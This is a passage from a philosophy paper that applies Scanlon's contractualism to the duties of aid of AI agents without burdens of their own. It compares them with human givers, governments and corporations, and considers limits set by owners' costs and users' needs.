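Arguing that so slight a reason is not enough to make anyone's silence *wrong* would require a minimum weight for reasons of rejection, which Scanlon's formula does not contain. His 2025 account of reasons also makes a minimum hard to state, because he doubts that we have a clear idea of a reason's strength apart from judgments about whether it is sufficient when it conflicts with other reasons. If he is right, it is hard to see what could make an unopposed reason insufficient.

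A duty to give trivial help sounds absurd largely because we imagine a busy person having to give it. The duty is less strange when helping is easy. Suppose a man at a bus stop knows that the last bus has gone, and out of indifference he lets a stranger wait there for half an hour. The stranger loses very little, but most of us would think the man had treated him badly, because telling him would have taken five words.

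Liao disagrees even about larger benefits. He imagines being so wealthy that buying a yacht would cost him very little, when someone else needs one to fulfil a dream of sailing round the world. Buying the yacht would be generous, Liao thinks, but he would have no duty to do it. In his view, we may have to help people obtain the things that everyone needs for a good life, such as food, water and education, but not whatever a particular person needs to pursue his own. If Liao is right, premise 2 is false, because one limit on duties of aid comes from the kind of thing people want and not from the helper's burdens.

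Cost complicates the yacht example, because a principle that required rich people to buy yachts for would-be sailors would soon require them to buy a great many, which would be a significant expense even for the very rich. We can remove that complication by supposing that the sailor needs information instead. I know that a port on his route has closed, and that he will waste a year's preparation if nobody tells him. Saying nothing would surely be wrong, even though sailing round the world is still not a universal need. I suspect that cost explains most of Liao's reaction, but if a reader still feels that the sailor has no claim, that is a real objection to the premise.

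### Going beyond duty

Philosophers call an act supererogatory if it is good to do but not wrong to leave undone. If the bookkeeper gave up her evenings to search unopened files for tenants in danger, this would be supererogatory, because nobody could demand that much of her. The same search seems to be a duty for the system, because searching doesn't burden it.

Pengelly (2023), in *The possibilities of machine morality*, argues that the idea of supererogation does not extend easily to machines, because human limits determine what people can reasonably expect of one another and machines do not share those limits. Pengelly concludes that machine supererogation, if possible at all, would need a very different justification. The zero-cost derivation supports a similar conclusion, because if all the help that somebody has reason to want is already a duty, the agent has none left to give out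 of generosity.

Other people's objections might make helping optional for an AI system. Suppose the tenants' dislike of having their files read is strong enough to defeat a duty to search them, but not strong enough to make searching wrong. The system may then search or not, and searching could be supererogatory even though the system sacrifices nothing.

A burden-free agent might also do good that it owes to nobody. Andreazza (2023), in *Contratualismo moral e os limites do dever de beneficência*, imagines a man who fells a beautiful hundred-year-old tree in his yard to avoid clearing up its leaves. We can criticise him for being blind to the tree's beauty, but on Scanlon's theory he did not owe it to us to keep it. If a burden-free agent looked after such a tree when nobody needed the agent's help, it would do more than it owed anyone.

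## How much contractualism demands of human beings, and why the limit may not carry over

Premise 2 assumes that contractualism limits how much human beings must do for one another, and that the limit comes from the burden that helping places on the helper. Ashford (2003), in *The demandingness of Scanlon's contractualism*, argues that there is hardly any limit while so many people are in desperate need. Scanlon thinks there is one, but his latest defence of it appeals partly to what people stand to lose as recipients of help. If he is right, premise 2 is not quite true, and we have to ask whether his reasons for a limit apply to an agent that gives help and never needs any.

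### Ashford's argument

Part of contractualism's appeal is that it seems to be impartial without making the extreme demands of utilitarianism, the theory that we should always produce as much well-being as we can. Ashford thinks that in the world as it is, the two theories demand about the same. Her reasoning, as García Gibson (2018), in *Contractualismo, autonomía y pobreza extrema*, reconstructs it, runs roughly as follows:

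1. Aid has a drastic and irrevocable effect on someone in extreme poverty, because it can decide whether she survives.
2. Giving aid costs the giver time and money that he could have used to make his own life better.
3. The weightiest reasons on both sides therefore concern well-being, and the person in poverty stands to lose far more of it than the giver does.
4. The giver also loses control over his own life. That is a terrible thing to lose, but starving to death is worse.
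5. So someone in extreme poverty can reasonably reject any principle that lets the giver stop while he is still much better off than she is.

García Gibson imagines an office worker who plays for a sports team twice a week and is saving up to build a holiday home. Giving up both would be a real loss to her. But if the same time and money would keep somebody from going hungry, that person has the stronger objection. Ashford's principle could require people to give most of their income to aid agencies and spend much of their spare time campaigning and raising funds.

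The demand is so heavy largely because most people give so little. García Gibson works with an estimate of $2,500 to $3,000 for saving one person in extreme poverty, and with figures of 1.29 billion such people and a billion inhabitants of rich countries. If everyone in the rich countries contributed, each would owe between $3,225 and $3,870. If half of them gave nothing, the rest would have to pay twice as much, or 645 million people would go without. (The sum treats saving someone as a single payment, which is optimistic.)

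Ashford's case would be stronger if, as Derek Parfit proposes in *Improving Scanlon's Contractualism*, people have more powerful grounds for rejecting a principle the worse off they are. Relieving an hour of pain would then matter more for someone who is in pain all day than for someone who is usually comfortable. Scanlon is inclined to agree that reasons can vary in this way.

Saying that the money is his does not help the giver much either. The Stanford Encyclopedia's *Contractualism*, which Ashford co-wrote, points out that owning something shows at most that nobody may take it from me by force, not that I may keep it when somebody else needs it. A contractualist also has to justify property rights themselves to people who own almost nothing.

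Ashford does not think this counts against contractualism. She thinks that when so many people are in desperate need, we should expect a theory that treats everyone as equals to be very demanding for those who can help. Her objection is that contractualism would remain exceedingly demanding in any world we could realistically bring about, whereas utilitarianism would become considerably less demanding if the state of the world improved.

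Contractualism may demand a great deal even where no one is poor, because it bans aggregation, or adding up different people's claims. In a country with no poverty but many cars, some pedestrians will die however carefully people drive. A pedestrian who dies loses far more than any one driver would lose by staying at home. A utilitarian can weigh the deaths against the total benefit of millions of journeys, but Scanlon's 1998 theory does not let the drivers add their inconveniences together. *Can Contractualism Save Us From Aggregation?* (Fried 2015) concludes more generally that, without such trade-offs, principles for ordinary conduct that carries some risk to others "would rule out all action". Contractualists who discount harms by their improbability can resist this conclusion, and Scanlon's change of mind about numbers may give him another way to do so. Neither reply does much to answer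 Ashford's argument about the world as it is, because there the person in need has the weightiest claim even when we compare people one at a time.

### Control over one's own life

Rahul Kumar defends a less demanding view in *Defending the Moral Moderate* (1999). According to Murphy's *Nonlegislative Justification*, Kumar argues that there is reason to reject a principle that requires a sacrifice whenever somebody else would gain more from it, because it would greatly reduce people's control over their lives. Kumar also insists that we are comparing principles for the general regulation of behaviour, which will shape the social world everybody lives in. So it is not enough to compare one donation's burden on the giver with its benefit to the recipient.

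García Gibson draws on the philosopher Joseph Raz to explain why a loss of control is more than a loss of well-being. Raz thinks that people direct their own lives only if they have an adequate range of options. He imagines a man who has fallen into a pit and will spend the rest of his life there. The man has enough food and does not suffer, but he can decide only such things as whether to eat now or later and whether to scratch his left ear. Under Ashford's principle, a giver could *do* many things, but at each moment the only permissible one would be whatever reduced poverty the most. She could not even choose a job because she liked it if another job would let her give more.

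This is a serious complaint, but people in poverty can make a similar one. Another of Raz's characters lives on a small island with a fierce animal that hunts her constantly, so she can think only about escaping it. Extreme hunger must be much like that. The giver might also say that a principle leaving no room for her own projects fails to respect her as a person, but a destitute person can say the same of a principle that lets her starve. Kumar has identified a weighty reason on the giver's side, but a defender of Ashford can accept this and still say that the destitute person's reason is weightier.

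García Gibson thinks there is still a limit. On his reading, contractualists find the strongest objection to each principle and choose the principle whose strongest objection is weakest. This also answers Thomas Nagel's worry that the rich might be able to reject every generous principle of aid and the poor every stingy one, leaving no principle that passes. Suppose a giver has ten units of time and money beyond what she needs to survive. The first three columns below follow García Gibson's illustrative figures, and the last adds a giver who has no burdens.

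| Units given away | Objection of the person in need | Objection of a human giver | Objection of a burden-free giver |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| 7 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| 10 | 0 | 4 | 0 |

If the only choices were giving five units and giving everything, the human giver would have to give everything, because her objection to that has a strength of 4, while the person in need's objection to receiving only five units has a strength of 5. But giving seven units is better than either, since nobody's objection to it is stronger than 3. García Gibson argues that the point does not depend on these numbers. Control over one's own life has some weight, however little, and we can always consider a principle that lets the giver keep so little that the person in need has hardly any objection.

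That last step assumes that losses shrink smoothly. If the giver's final unit would buy the medicine that keeps somebody alive, the complaint about that unit is not tiny. Even when the argument works, it might leave the giver only an occasional free evening. It fails for a burden-free giver because the objections in the last column are all zero, so giving everything is the only principle in the table that nobody has an objection to.

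### When the costs add up

Counting a giver's burdens over a lifetime seems to protect the giver better. Murphy accepts this way of counting, although he rejects most appeals to the effects of principles. If I accept a principle for one case, I should be ready to follow it in every relevantly similar case, so I can fairly cite the total burden that would place on me. I don't have to imagine that everyone else accepts the principle too.

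But Murphy thinks that any limit this produces would have to be very high. When hardly anyone does their share, a conscientious giver will never run out of people to help. Suppose she need not give more than a fifth of her lifetime income, and she reaches that total at fifty. The next person she could save would still lose far more by dying than she has given up in total. If we only compare burdens, it is hard to see how she could justify stopping there.

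He concludes that contractualism is the wrong theory for this part of morality. In his view, it explains why we may not treat particular people in certain ways, whereas duties of beneficence (duties to promote other people's welfare) fall on all of us collectively and leave us some choice about whom to help. If I use up my resources on one person, somebody else in similar need cannot complain that I wronged her. The same would be true of a burden-free agent, which would still run out of time or electricity, though it could not keep any back for itself.

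Another way to limit beneficence starts from the kinds of help that we owe one another. Gilabert discusses Garrett Cullity's principle that you do not violate beneficence by pursuing something if it would be absurd to deny that your pursuing it can give other people a duty to help you. For example, if your neighbours ought to help you get to your brother's wedding, beneficence can hardly require you to skip it and work an extra shift for charity. Gilabert finds the principle reasonable but doubts that it sets a fixed limit. A musician's well-off friends might have a duty to help him collect expensive instruments, but not if someone else in their circle is starving.

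Cullity's principle protects only agents whose pursuits can give others a reason to help them. A burden-free agent has no wedding to attend or collection to complete. If nobody could owe it help with anything for the agent's own sake, the principle does not permit it to do anything except help others.

### Grey's organ

Parfit also presses the problem of demandingness, but through a claim he attributes to Scanlon and calls the Greater Burden Claim. It says that you cannot reasonably reject a principle because it burdens you if every alternative would impose a much greater burden on others. In Parfit's Case One, Grey could give White one of his organs, which would shorten Grey's life by a few years and lengthen White's by many. Most of us think that the gift would be admirable but that Grey has no duty to make it. Parfit argues that, on Scanlon's view, White could reasonably reject any principle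 that let Grey keep the organ.

By the same reasoning, we would have to give up money, property, time or energy whenever someone else would gain significantly more than we lost. Scanlon calls this the General Narrow Benefit Requirement. It is "narrow" because it depends only on how a particular act affects the people involved.

Scanlon replies that he meant to consider more than this, including the general effects a principle has on the people who live under it. If White rejects the principle that lets Grey keep his organ, she is asking that people in general be able to demand organs from anyone who would benefit less from having them. But people have reason to want security, which here means confidence that nobody will take their organs.

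Scanlon points out that White and Grey each have reason to want both the power to make demands and security against them. White needs an organ today, but the principle she wants would also make her, like everyone else, a potential donor for the rest of her life. Each person therefore has to weigh the advantage of being able to make demands against the disadvantage of being exposed to them.

White's advantage is also smaller because the principle applies to her too. Suppose Grey's organ could keep White alive for fifteen years. She may keep it only until somebody turns up who would benefit more. If there is a one in three chance of this each year, she can expect to keep the organ for about three years. The next owner's position is no better. Scanlon compares White's mistake to that of the man in Kant's example who wants to borrow money by making a promise he does not intend to keep. If everyone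 could permissibly do this, and people knew it, nobody would believe the promise and he would not get the loan. Scanlon concludes that White's reason for rejecting the permissive principle is insufficient, though he allows that others may dispute this.

He does not claim that every demand for help undermines itself in this way. The pond rescue does not, and neither does much of the aid Ashford has in mind, because nobody can take back a meal that someone has eaten or a vaccination that someone has had. The undermining effect therefore protects people much better against demands for their organs than against demands for their money. To limit demands for money, Scanlon has to rely on people's reasons for wanting not to be constantly on call.

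We then have to weigh security against help. A critic may suspect that Scanlon first decided how much people owe one another and then described the result as a judgment about reasons. Since anyone might need help or have to give it, we might hope to avoid this problem by asking each person whether she would, for example, give up her right to keep her organs in return for a right to demand one when she needed it.

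If the sensible answer is no, nobody has sufficient reason to impose the exchange on others. But Scanlon thinks a yes would not settle the matter, because sensible people might choose differently. One woman might accept the exchange as a kind of insurance, while her sister might prefer to keep what she has and take her chances. A principle that lets people demand organs would take that choice away from both of them. Anyone legislating for all must therefore count people's wish to decide this for themselves as a further reason, though it has force only where either choice would be reasonable.

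Murphy would object to the appeal to general effects. If everybody accepted a principle that permits people to take a kidney by force to save a life, we would all be anxious and mistrustful, but Murphy asks why that matters in a world where almost nobody accepts it. This is a particular problem for the appeal to the undermining effect, because if few people believed they could claim organs, White could take Grey's and probably keep it. Murphy suggests that a contractualist could rely instead on Scanlon's remark, in an earlier essay, that people can reasonably decline to treat their lives and bodies as "on call" whenever others need saving. Grey has that reason whatever other people accept. On Murphy's approach, the limit depends more directly on the giver's own reasons, much as premise 2 says.

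Scanlon thinks he has explained why contractualism does not require us to hand things over whenever someone else would gain more from them, but he allows that more specific duties of aid may be "quite demanding". He also concedes that the theory persistently tends towards maximal demands and has difficulty limiting them. He attributes this tendency to the interactive character of contractualist justification, because whether I can reasonably reject a principle depends on other people's reasons for wanting it. The philosopher Gerald Gaus, by contrast, asks only whether each person has sufficient reason, by his own standards, to accept a moral rule. If one person thinks that the poor deserve no help, Gaus's test rules out a duty to help them. Scanlon questions whether this respects the people who need the help.

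He regards contractualism's pull towards demanding conclusions as partly a strength, because it explains why morality seems to many people to require more than we usually admit. He also objects to measuring demandingness only by what givers sacrifice, since a lenient principle is demanding too for people in need, who must accept what happens to them when nobody helps. He is less comfortable with how unclear the weighing is. Although it seems obvious that Grey may keep his organ, it is much less obvious how reasons for wanting security compare with reasons for wanting help.

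### An agent that only gives

Scanlon's reply is about human beings. He makes no claim about agents without burdens, so what follows is an inference from his text. Suppose a burden-free agent keeps a weather log in a mountain hut and runs on a battery that nobody else is using. A blizzard has trapped White in the hut, and she needs the battery to power her oxygen machine. If the agent gives it to her, the agent will shut down for good. Suppose also that a principle of aid can apply to burden-free agents alone.

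Grey could say that he wanted to be secure against demands for his organs. The agent has no such reason, even though it would lose everything it runs on and Grey would lose only a few years. It does not mind being on call or shutting down. García Gibson's giver could at least keep what she needed to survive, but the agent has no personal reason to ask even for that.

Humans and agents also no longer share the roles of giver and receiver. The agent will never need anything for its own sake, so it will never receive aid, and White will never have to give any under this principle, which does not apply to her. She could therefore demand batteries from burden-free agents without giving up any security of her own. Her sister, who preferred to keep her organs and take her chances, has no similar reason to refuse this arrangement. Scanlon's reason for letting people decide for themselves depended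 on there being two reasonable choices, and here there seems to be only one.

The undermining effect also does not weaken White's claim. Nobody can use this principle to take the battery from her once she has it, because she is not a burden-free agent. Whether another human being could demand it depends on the principles that govern human beings, including any limits Scanlon has successfully defended.

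Something like undermining can still happen to help the agent is already giving. Suppose the agent still has its battery and is guiding a lost climber down the mountain by phone. If it had to switch to anyone who needed it slightly more, the climber could be left alone on a ledge halfway down. People who depend on such an agent have reason to want it to finish helping them, and this may justify a rule against abandoning them. Such a rule would affect how the agent divides its help among people, but it would not entitle the agent to stop helping.

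Other parts of Scanlon's reply still apply to a burden-free agent. We have to consider the general effects of a principle, and people may want to decide for themselves whether to accept help. If the agent shuts down for White's sake, people it could have saved next winter may also object. But all these reasons belong to people other than the agent. Scanlon says that the interactive character of justification creates the pull towards heavy demands and also offers a way to limit it, because receivers must take account of givers' reasons for wanting security. A burden-free giver has no such reasons, so that particular limit is lost while the pull remains.

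As extreme poverty declines, human beings may have to give less, because the milder needs that remain do not outweigh their reasons for keeping some time and money for themselves. A burden-free agent has no such reasons, so an improvement in the world would not restore the limit on its duty to aid. Even if nobody were starving, it would have to help people with problems as minor as lost luggage.

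Premise 2 therefore needs a small correction. If Scanlon is right about Grey, the limit on what human beings must give rests both on the burdens of the person giving now and on the fact that the receiver may have to give later, which reduces what she gains. The premise should say that limits on aid rest on the burdens people bear because they may be called on to help. The corrected premise still supports the argument, since a burden-free agent bears no such burdens.

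With this correction, it matters more which agents a principle covers. If a single principle of aid applied to everyone able to help, White could not demand the agent's battery without allowing others to demand her own belongings in the same way. Scanlon's reply would then apply again in full, and the agent would benefit from a limit that only human beings had any reason to want.

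## Whether principles may differ for human and artificial agents

White's claim to the battery in the mountain hut rested on a principle that applied only to burden-free agents. The formula quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia's *Contractualism* mentions principles "for the general regulation of behaviour", but a principle can be general without giving everybody the same duties. For example, the principle that doctors must keep their patients' secrets applies to anyone who becomes a doctor, although most people never do. The question is whether having no burdens can define a standpoint, as being a doctor does, or is the kind of personal peculiarity that is excluded from generic reasons.

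### How finely a standpoint may be described

Imagine a lifeboat volunteer, Dora, who loves getting up for a rescue at three in the morning. A principle about how many calls a volunteer must answer would still let her sleep through some, because anyone in her position has reason to want sleep. Only such generic reasons count, so Dora's enthusiasm does not add to her duties. Someone might say the same about an agent that loses nothing by helping, since it occupies the standpoint of a helper, and helpers in general have reason to want a limit on how much they must help.

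Familiar principles often distinguish between people. Parents have to get up when their baby cries at night, but a neighbour who hears it may go back to sleep. A shopkeeper may give her cousin a job, but a civil servant may not. Scanlon's principles can include such distinctions because they are "general conclusions about the status of various kinds of reasons for action" (quoted in Everson, *A Unified Moral Terrain?*), rather than short rules like "Don't steal". Such a principle can treat tiredness as a good reason for one person to stop helping and as no reason at all for another.

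The rescue principle already allows for some differences in how much helping burdens the helper. Wading into Singer's pond is a slight sacrifice for most people, but the cold might kill someone with a weak heart, so the principle does not require her to go in. It makes no such exception for someone who merely dislikes getting wet. Having no burdens seems more like having a weak heart than like disliking getting wet, though it would increase what the principle requires rather than reduce it.

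People have good reasons to want principles to ignore tastes. If enjoying rescues increased a volunteer's duties, Dora would have reason to hide her enjoyment. Her duties would also shrink whenever she got bored, so nobody could be sure what to expect of her. A burden-free agent is closer to the parent than to Dora in that it has no reason to hide its condition, and the condition affects every kind of help it could give and lasts until somebody rebuilds or retrains it.

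It makes sense to stop dividing standpoints when a further division would not change anyone's reasons, or would change them too little to be worth tracking. We could otherwise continue until each standpoint had a single occupant. So contractualists don't need to settle in advance how finely to divide standpoints. They can ask whether anyone could reasonably reject the coarser principle or the finer one.

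### Why people in need would want a separate principle

Suppose a common principle allows every helper, human or not, to stop after giving a certain amount of help, while a divided principle allows humans to stop at the same point but requires burden-free agents to continue. Human helpers do equally well under both, and burden-free agents have nothing at stake, but people in need do better under the divided principle. Someone stuck on a roof in a flood could fairly ask why a limit that protects tired people should allow a machine that never tires to leave her there. Unless the division itself harms somebody, she can reasonably reject the common principle.

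A standpoint common to human and artificial agents could also be bad for human beings. If burden-free machines did most of the helping, the typical helper would lose nothing by helping, and we might conclude that helpers in general had no reason to want a limit on the duty to aid. A contractualist can avoid this conclusion by considering the strongest objection that any helper has, rather than the typical helper's. But then the limit rests entirely on the reasons of human helpers, which do not support extending it to machines.

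The divided principle exempts human beings from a requirement that it imposes on other agents, because those agents bear no burden in carrying on. A critic might call the exemption unfair, and the Stanford Encyclopedia's *Contractualism* does allow a person to reject a principle that arbitrarily exempts some people from a burden everyone else bears, but here the other agents have no such burden. The exemption would be arbitrary if it depended on whether an agent was artificial. Mogensen's Artemis may be a robot, but she has projects of her own, and she could object to a principle that gave her unlimited duties because she was built in a factory. The separate standpoint therefore has to be that of agents without burdens, rather than of machines as such.

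### What a separate principle would cost

A weak objection to having two principles of aid instead of one is that it adds a little complexity, since the law already distinguishes between dozens of kinds of driver. A more serious objection is that people may be unable to tell which agents have burdens. A traveller who asks an airport's AI system to find her suitcase does not know whether it has any, and neither do experts. The company that runs the system would have an interest in the answer. It might say the system had no burdens when it wanted the system to work all night, but claim that it had needs when customers complained about being cut off.

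This uncertainty matters less where the need is greatest. The tenant whose flat is filling with carbon monoxide should be warned whether or not the system that reads her file has burdens, because even a human bookkeeper would have to warn her. How we classify the agent matters most when the need is small or the agent has already helped many times. Wrongly treating an agent with projects as burden-free could force it to spend its life on trivial tasks such as proofreading menus, while the opposite mistake would leave some menus with misprints. While we are unsure, it therefore seems reasonable to apply the separate principle to serious needs and to be slower to apply it to trivial ones.

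AI systems also act in roles that people used to fill. The cognitive scientist Steve Torrance, in *Will Robots Need Their Own Ethics?*, distinguishes moral producers, who have duties to others, from moral consumers, to whom others have duties. He thinks that a robot soldier or a hospital's decision system might be a producer without being a consumer. He proposes a "paraethics" for robots, with its own precepts for policing, medical care, education and other fields. But he also expects people to want much the same behaviour from these robots as from human beings, so a separate code might turn out to have familiar contents. (Semler's case against treating conscious and non-conscious moral agents as interchangeable is about who should make a decision, which is a different matter.)

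A pharmacist might answer a pharmacy's telephone line on some nights and an AI system on others. Callers want to know that neither will reveal their prescriptions and that both will warn them about a dangerous combination of drugs. If the two followed different principles here, callers could not rely on either until they knew which one had answered. The value of common expectations is therefore a reason to hold both to the same minimum, but not to the same maximum, because a caller who gets an extra forty minutes of patient explanation from the AI loses nothing she was counting on. The pharmacist may lose something if her manager then expects an extra forty minutes from her too. That would be a burden on someone other than the AI agent, so it bears on premise 4.

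None of these drawbacks seems serious enough to justify giving burden-free agents the same limit as humans in every case, but they do affect which agents we should treat as burden-free and how confidently.

### Governments and corporations

We already live among powerful agents that have no welfare of their own. Governments are an example, although the people who work for them do have welfare. If the argument about burden-free agents is right, we should expect governments to have fewer options than individuals. Nagel reaches this conclusion in *Ruthlessness in Public Life*. He says that moral principles express concern both with what will happen and with what one is doing. Concern with what one is doing explains why individuals may not violate other people's rights and why they need not contribute to the general good in everything they do. Institutions, however, "are not persons and do not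 have private lives". Nagel concludes that public officials have no right to indulge themselves or favour their friends in dealing with citizens, and that they must be much more impartial than a private person.

In a footnote, Nagel imagines a giant with immense power living among millions of ordinary people. He doubts that the giant would have to act mainly on impersonal grounds, because it would presumably have a personal life that made some claims on it. He adds that the state is the closest thing we know to such a giant, but has no personal life to encumber it. A powerful AI with no burdens of its own would be like the state in this respect.

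Nagel also thinks some constraints on governments are weaker than those on individuals. If a man with an income of $2,000 a year points a gun at a man with an income of $100,000 and takes his wallet, that is robbery. If the government takes part of the richer man's salary under threat of prison and spends some of it on the poorer man's health care, that is taxation, and Nagel considers it legitimate. Governments may also conscript soldiers, but a robbery victim may not force another victim to help fight off the robbers. Nagel still thinks no government may commit certain acts, such as torture and massacre, for the sake of good results.

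If an AI resembled a government in every relevant way, it would lose some of its constraints along with its options, and the conclusion about burden-free agents would be half wrong. But Nagel gives different reasons for the loss of options and the loss of constraints. Officials lack a right of self-indulgence because there is no reason, in their case, to leave room for personal attachments. A legislature may impose taxes partly because voters can remove its members and a constitution protects individual rights. An AI system that took rich people's savings would also have no private life, but nobody would have elected it and no court would be supervising it, so it would be much more like the man with the gun than like a legislature.

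Nagel's method also supports a separate principle for burden-free agents. He thinks that private and public morality both come from the same basic constraints, and that we can apply these directly to institutions instead of starting with private morality and making exceptions for officials. He would base the constraints on what is acceptable to each person, from a point of view that represents the essentials of every individual's standpoint. That is close to Scanlon's test, which a contractualist could likewise apply directly to burden-free agents.

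Critics call utilitarianism impersonal, coldly calculating and interested only in consequences. In *Utilitarianism as a Public Philosophy*, the political philosopher Robert Goodin agrees that these traits are faults in a code for private life but thinks they are virtues in a code for public officials. A father would hurt his family if he calculated the effects of every kindness, but a minister would be grossly irresponsible not to calculate the effects of a war. Goodin also thinks that officials must sometimes "dirty their hands" by doing things that would be wrong for a private person.

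Some of what Goodin says fits a burden-free agent very well. He objects that nobody could live as a strict utilitarian, because the calculations would take up all her time and attention. That objection does not apply to an agent with no other use for its time. But much of his case depends on the work of officials, who make policies that affect a great many people at once and so have to go by interests that nearly everyone shares. In *Public Service Utilitarianism as a Role Responsibility* (1998), he also appeals to the responsibilities of public roles, which he extends to ordinary citizens when they vote. Voters have private lives, so for Goodin the public role matters, not the absence of personal interests. An AI system that allocated a country's hospital beds would have such a role, but one that helped a single patient fill in a form would not.

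Corporations also test the claim that an agent without burdens has no limit of its own. A bakery company has no welfare, but few people think that it must give its bread to anyone who would like some. The obvious explanation is that its owners want an income, its staff want their wages and its lenders want their money back. If all these people disappeared, leaving a full warehouse and a self-driving van, it would be hard to say why the van should not deliver the bread to people who would like it. The bakery is therefore compatible with the claim, but it gives a reason for caution about premise 4, because the people around an agent with no burdens may still have burdens themselves.

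### Whether governments can appeal to the difference between acts and omissions

Sunstein and Vermeule (2005), in *Is Capital Punishment Morally Required?*, deny that governments can excuse themselves by saying they merely failed to act. They assume for the sake of argument that each execution prevents about eighteen murders, as one national study of the United States suggested. If so, a government that declines to execute murderers chooses a policy under which more people die, and most of the additional dead are innocent. They conclude that, if the evidence holds up, capital punishment may be obligatory, not just permissible.

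Sunstein and Vermeule's main reason is that a government is always choosing between policies. It acts whether it chooses prison sentences and programmes for former prisoners, or those same measures together with the death penalty. They imagine an absolute monarch who has defined homicide, set the penalties for it and drawn the limits of self-defence. When her subjects start killing one another, she says she is exercising her natural liberty not to intervene. Sunstein and Vermeule call her claim farcical, because she made the rules under which the killings take place.

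An AI system that answers one tenant's question about her boiler has not made the rules for anyone. The company that decides how millions of copies will behave is more like the monarch, and if it instructs them never to warn people in danger, it can hardly claim to have done nothing. This part of the argument therefore places responsibility on developers, who do have burdens, and not on every agent they build.

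Sunstein and Vermeule suggest liberty as one reason the distinction between acts and omissions might matter for individuals. Requiring people to help others takes away much of their freedom to live as they like, while forbidding them to harm others does not. Officials cannot complain that their liberty suffers when citizens ask for protection against rape or domestic violence, and a burden-free agent has no such complaint either. If liberty were the only reason for treating harm differently from a failure to help, the agent would lose its constraints against harm along with the limits on its duty to aid. The argument about burden-free agents therefore works only if victims of harm have some complaint that people left without help do not.

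Carol Steiker (2005), in *No, Capital Punishment is Not Morally Required*, accepts that governments are a special kind of moral agent and reports that other scholars have given powerful reasons to reject the deterrence studies. She objects that Sunstein and Vermeule have to abandon a second distinction, between killing people on purpose and knowingly or recklessly letting them die. She also argues that an execution is a punishment, and so can be unjust in ways that other killings are not. Steiker adds that if only the number of deaths mattered, a government might have to punish an offender by harming his innocent relatives, provided this deterred enough murders.

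Steiker's reply implies that even if an AI has special duties to protect people, failing to protect them is not always equivalent to killing them. Scanlon could accept that conclusion but not all of her reasons for it, because he thinks an agent's intentions are not directly relevant to whether an act is permissible, as the Stanford Encyclopedia's *Contractualism* reports. He would have to explain the difference by comparing what principles permitting executions and principles permitting failures to prevent murder would mean for the people living under them.

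*Doing, Allowing, and the State* defends constraints on governments without relying on intention, by distinguishing acting from doing harm. Suppose a driver accidentally mounts the pavement and is heading for a pedestrian. She has to act to avoid killing him, perhaps by steering into a wall, but if she does nothing and hits him, she has still killed him. Similarly, a government may have to do a great deal to avoid imprisoning innocent people, but imprisoning them is still something it does to them. So even if a government can never do nothing, it can distinguish the harm it does from the harm it allows.

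Sunstein and Vermeule might reply that governments have special responsibilities to protect their citizens, which could make allowing harm as bad as doing it. *Doing, Allowing, and the State* answers that such responsibilities strengthen both kinds of duty. A bodyguard fails her employer if she lets somebody punch him, but also if she punches him herself. In addition, no one can acquire a duty to violate another person's rights. I cannot give you a right to somebody else's music player by promising it to you, and I likewise cannot acquire a duty to stab a stranger by becoming your bodyguard.

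A burden-free agent's duties of aid are stronger for a different reason, namely that it has no burdens to weigh against them. But the same symmetry seems to hold. Unlike a burden-free driver, a human driver has some reason to mind wrecking her car against the wall. Removing the agent's burdens removes its excuses for failing to help, along with any excuse for doing harm when avoiding it would be burdensome. This gives us no reason to think its constraints weaken as its duties of aid grow.

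Lee, in *Deontology, Political Morality, and the State*, is less sure that the distinction between doing and allowing harm is enough to protect constraints. He agrees with Sunstein and Vermeule that a government cannot avoid acting, but he thinks their argument proves too much. One study attributed 12,545 road deaths between 1995 and 2005 to the repeal of federal speed limits in the United States. On their reasoning, Lee says, the government killed all those people, and even an absurdly low speed limit might be obligatory. But he also thinks that duties to protect people make the distinction harder to rely on. In one of his cases, a prison guard tells a woman called Sophie that he will free five children from a dangerous camp if she shoots another prisoner. Perhaps she must refuse if the children are strangers, but Lee finds the case much harder if they are her own.

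Lee's harder cases matter here because a burden-free agent might owe strangers as much help as a parent owes her children. But Lee also considers a father who could save his five children by killing someone else for organs, and he has no doubt that the father may not do it. Few duties of aid are stronger than a parent's, so if that duty does not permit the killing, a burden-free agent's duty to help strangers is unlikely to permit it merely because helping them is no burden to the agent.

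## Other people's burdens as limits on AI aid

According to Premise 4, when a helper has no burdens of its own, other people's burdens do not limit how much it must help. The bakery example already gave some reason to doubt this, because the company has no welfare but its staff still want their wages. When an AI agent helps people, it uses someone's electricity, reads someone's files and interrupts someone's evening. Any of these people might object to a principle that requires the agent to help wherever it can.

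Other people's objections could affect the agent's duties in two ways. They might make helping optional, as it is for a lifeboat volunteer who has been out all night and may answer one more call or go to bed. Or they might only make some kinds of help impermissible, while the agent must still give the rest. The second possibility is consistent with the argument's conclusion, since the agent would still have no right to withhold the help it is permitted to give.

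### The people who pay

Suppose a company's system handles ten million conversations a day, and checking each one for a chance to help someone outside the conversation costs a fifth of a penny. The company would pay £20,000 a day, or £7.3 million a year. Each check adds to the company's bill but not to the system's own sacrifice.

A fifth of a penny is obviously too little to matter when a life is at stake. But the owners can object to the total cost over the years, just as a human giver can. Any limit on what human givers owe therefore applies to the owners too, and premise 4 is false of help that costs somebody money. However, the owners can only count the extra cost of helping. A company that would run its invoice checker anyway can't count the price of the whole machine as the cost of sending a text message.

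Companies also worry about lawsuits. A tenant might break her ankle hurrying downstairs after a false alarm, or a supplier might sue because the system disclosed its records. These burdens are real, but their size depends on laws that people can change. A company that fears being sued for honest warnings has a good reason to ask for legal protection, but a much weaker reason to withhold a warning and let a tenant suffocate in the meantime.

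Developers have a further reason to want their products to stick to their intended tasks. An invoice checker that also attempts rescues is hard to test, and when it makes a bad decision, there may be nobody who knows how to correct it. This reason weighs most heavily against help that involves new and irreversible actions, such as moving money or breaking into a computer to shut off a valve, and very little against sending a text. The public shares it to some extent, because people want somebody to be accountable for what these systems do.

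Even the limit that comes from money, which works like the limit on human giving, gives an option to the company's owners rather than to the agent. Suppose the company may reasonably decide that a million pounds a year is enough to spend on strangers. The agent must then help until it has spent the million and stop there, because the rest of the money belongs to the company. The owners may choose to raise the figure next year.

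### What users can rely on

Suppose a woman is using an AI system to write an appeal against a planning decision, and the appeal is due at five o'clock. If the system repeatedly stops to trace strangers' luggage, she may miss the deadline. She could not reasonably object if the system paused for a minute to call an ambulance for someone, but she could object to the interruptions for luggage. If the system could trace luggage while it worked on her appeal, she would have no complaint, and the company would pay for the extra computing.

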